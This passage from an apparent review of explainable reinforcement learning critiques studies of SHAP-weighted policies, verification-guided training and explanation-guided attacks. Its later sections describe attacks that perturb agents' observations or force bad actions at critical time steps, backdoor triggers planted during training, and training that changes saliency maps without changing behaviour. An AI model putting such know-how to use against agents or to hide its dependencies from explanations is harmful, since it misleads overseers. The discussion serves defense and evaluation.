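| Scaled distance, density and gap | −144.8 |

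Adding the importance score, density, lowered the return by 3.3, about as much as you'd expect by chance. Adding the gap raised it by 7.2, which is harder to explain by chance. Yang and colleagues suggest that density did badly because training was short, so they measured it on an almost untrained network, and they recommend switching it off in such cases. That may be right, but they ran this experiment on only one task and didn't try the gap without density. Their results support using verification to guide training, but there is no evidence yet that the importance scores help.

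They also say that verification is slow, that the tool cannot handle randomness or unknown environments when a property spans several steps, and that adjusting the reward may not work for complicated properties.

### Letting Shapley values decide which states are similar

Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, build the scores into the policy itself. Their algorithm, RSA2C, is an actor-critic method, in which one component (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates their value. The actor isn't a neural network. It stores a limited set of representative states and chooses an action by combining what it has learned at the stored states most similar to the current one. The similarity of states $s$ and $s_j$ is

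$$\exp\Big(-\tfrac12 \sum_i w_i\,(s_i - s_{j,i})^2\Big), \qquad w_i = \max(\phi_i, \varepsilon_0),$$

where $\phi_i$ is the importance of feature $i$, computed from Shapley values of the critic's value estimate, and $\varepsilon_0$ is a small minimum. A difference in an important feature makes two states count as less alike, so the policy responds more sharply to that feature. One version, KME, uses marginal sampling and the other, CME, conditional sampling. (The paper's introduction swaps the usual names for the two kinds of sampling, but its formulas are clear.) The critic does not use the weights, so that errors in the scores don't feed back into the estimates that produce them.

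The table gives average returns over ten training runs. BipedalWalker is a two-legged robot, and Ant is a four-legged one with 105 readings. Soft actor-critic is a standard algorithm that uses neural networks.

| Method | Pendulum | BipedalWalker | Ant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RSA2C, marginal | −140 | 279 | 962 |
| RSA2C, conditional | −142 | 276 | 971 |
| Same method, equal weights | −693 | 265 | 957 |
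| Same method, no Shapley values | −719 | 264 | 954 |
| Soft actor-critic | −161 | 314 | 3,764 |
| PPO | −205 | 202 | 677 |

The Shapley weights make a huge difference in Pendulum, a small one in BipedalWalker and almost none in Ant. Li, Shan and colleagues attribute the Ant result to the limited capacity of this kind of policy. In Ant, RSA2C trained in 508 seconds, compared with 10,288 for soft actor-critic, but it reached only about a quarter of soft actor-critic's return.

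Differences in scale could explain part of the gain in Pendulum. The policy receives the cosine and sine of the angle, which range from −1 to 1, and the angular velocity, which ranges from −8 to 8. If these are raw readings, velocity dominates the similarity under equal weights, and any method that gave it less weight would help. One simple control would be to divide each reading by its standard deviation. Another would be to assign the learned weights to the wrong features. If that worked equally well, the Shapley values would not be the reason for the gain.

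Another problem is that Shapley values of a value estimate measure how much each feature contributes to the predicted value, not how useful it is for choosing an action. RSA2C would therefore make a policy more sensitive to a game's displayed score even if that score never affected the best move.

Li, Shan and colleagues conclude that the scores make the policy more robust to noisy observations. With noise of variance 0.01, the marginal version's return in BipedalWalker fell from 279 to 273, while soft actor-critic's fell from 314 to 252. But with equal weights the return fell by less than 1, and in Ant all the versions were stable, so in these two tasks the stability seems to come from the similarity-based policy, not the scores. The paper proves a bound on the loss that an adversary's bounded perturbations can cause, but its experiments use only random noise.

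The evidence for interpretability is a set of plots that fit the physics. In Pendulum, the marginal version often relied mainly on one feature, while the conditional version spread importance more evenly. Li, Shan and colleagues give a sensible physical explanation for both patterns, and both versions earned nearly the same return, so a sensible explanation is weak evidence that either set of scores is correct.

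### Explanations as a guide to attack and repair

Some explanations score time steps instead of features, estimating how much the final result depends on the agent's action at each one. Cheng and colleagues describe how researchers have used both kinds of score to attack agents. In one study, an attacker used feature scores to perturb one team member's observations, and the whole team's performance dropped. In others, attackers forced bad actions at the time steps that an explanation marked as critical. Interfering with 10% of the time steps was enough to reduce the reward substantially.

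The same information can help a defender. In a simulated contest called You Shall Not Pass, an opponent can confuse the agent by pretending to fall over. Researchers compared games the agent won with games it lost, found the moments when this trick worked, and hid the opponent from the agent at those moments. The agent then won much more often. Another method, SHINE, looks for backdoors, hidden triggers that someone planted during training. It finds the states where a trigger seems to be active and the features that the policy's decisions in those states share, then retrains the policy to ignore those features.

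Researchers also use critical steps to repair weak policies. An early method tried random actions at the critical steps of lost games and stored any that turned a loss into a win. Later methods restarted training from the critical states, but the agents tended to overfit to them. Mixing those states with the normal starting positions reduced the overfitting. Some researchers judge an explanation by how much the repaired agent improves. This test is useful in practice, but extra training from varied positions may help even if the explanation is wrong, so the test needs a comparison with training from randomly chosen states.

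### Why a more damaging attack may not mean a better explanation

Cheng and colleagues report that attacks guided by high-fidelity explanations do more damage than attacks guided by low-fidelity ones. The usual fidelity test is nearly the same experiment as an attack, since it also disturbs the critical features or moments and measures the loss of performance. The agreement between the two is therefore close to guaranteed, and the damage from an attack adds little evidence about an explanation's fidelity.

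Damage is a fair test if an explanation is meant to show which moments matter for the return, but it is a poor test of what the network computes. The car at the two road junctions relies on the sign equally at both, but only a wrong turn at the second lowers its return. An attacker would choose the second junction, and could do so from the map without knowing anything about the policy. Similarly, a list of dangerous moments based on the rules of a game might guide a very damaging attack without explaining anything about the network.

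An accurate explanation can still lead to a weak attack, for example if the feature it highlights is redundant or saturated, or if the attacker tuned the attack badly. Comparing explanations by the damage the attacks do makes sense only if each explanation guides the same attack with the same budget, and if attacks on randomly chosen features or moments serve as a baseline.

### Testing a policy trained on its own scores

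Once a policy has been trained to improve an importance score, we can't use that score to judge whether the policy itself has improved. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) catalogues attacks, such as that of Ghorbani and colleagues, that change the explanation but not the prediction. Training that rewards a certain kind of saliency map may unintentionally do the same, changing the map but not the policy's actions.

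Reintrainer largely avoids this problem because its verifier's proof is valid even if the sensitivity scores that shaped the training were poor. RSA2C's weights are part of its policy, so they describe how sharply the policy reacts to each feature, but showing that the task requires those features takes outside evidence.

DIGR's obvious missing test is a removal map of the student. Xing and colleagues define blur and gradient maps for both teacher and student, but the loss compares only the teacher's blur map with the student's gradient map. An independent test should use states outside the recorded set and a perturbation other than blur, such as moving an object or swapping in a patch from another frame. If replacing a background patch changes the student's action but the student's gradient map is blank there, training has hidden a dependence that the teacher's noisier map might have revealed.
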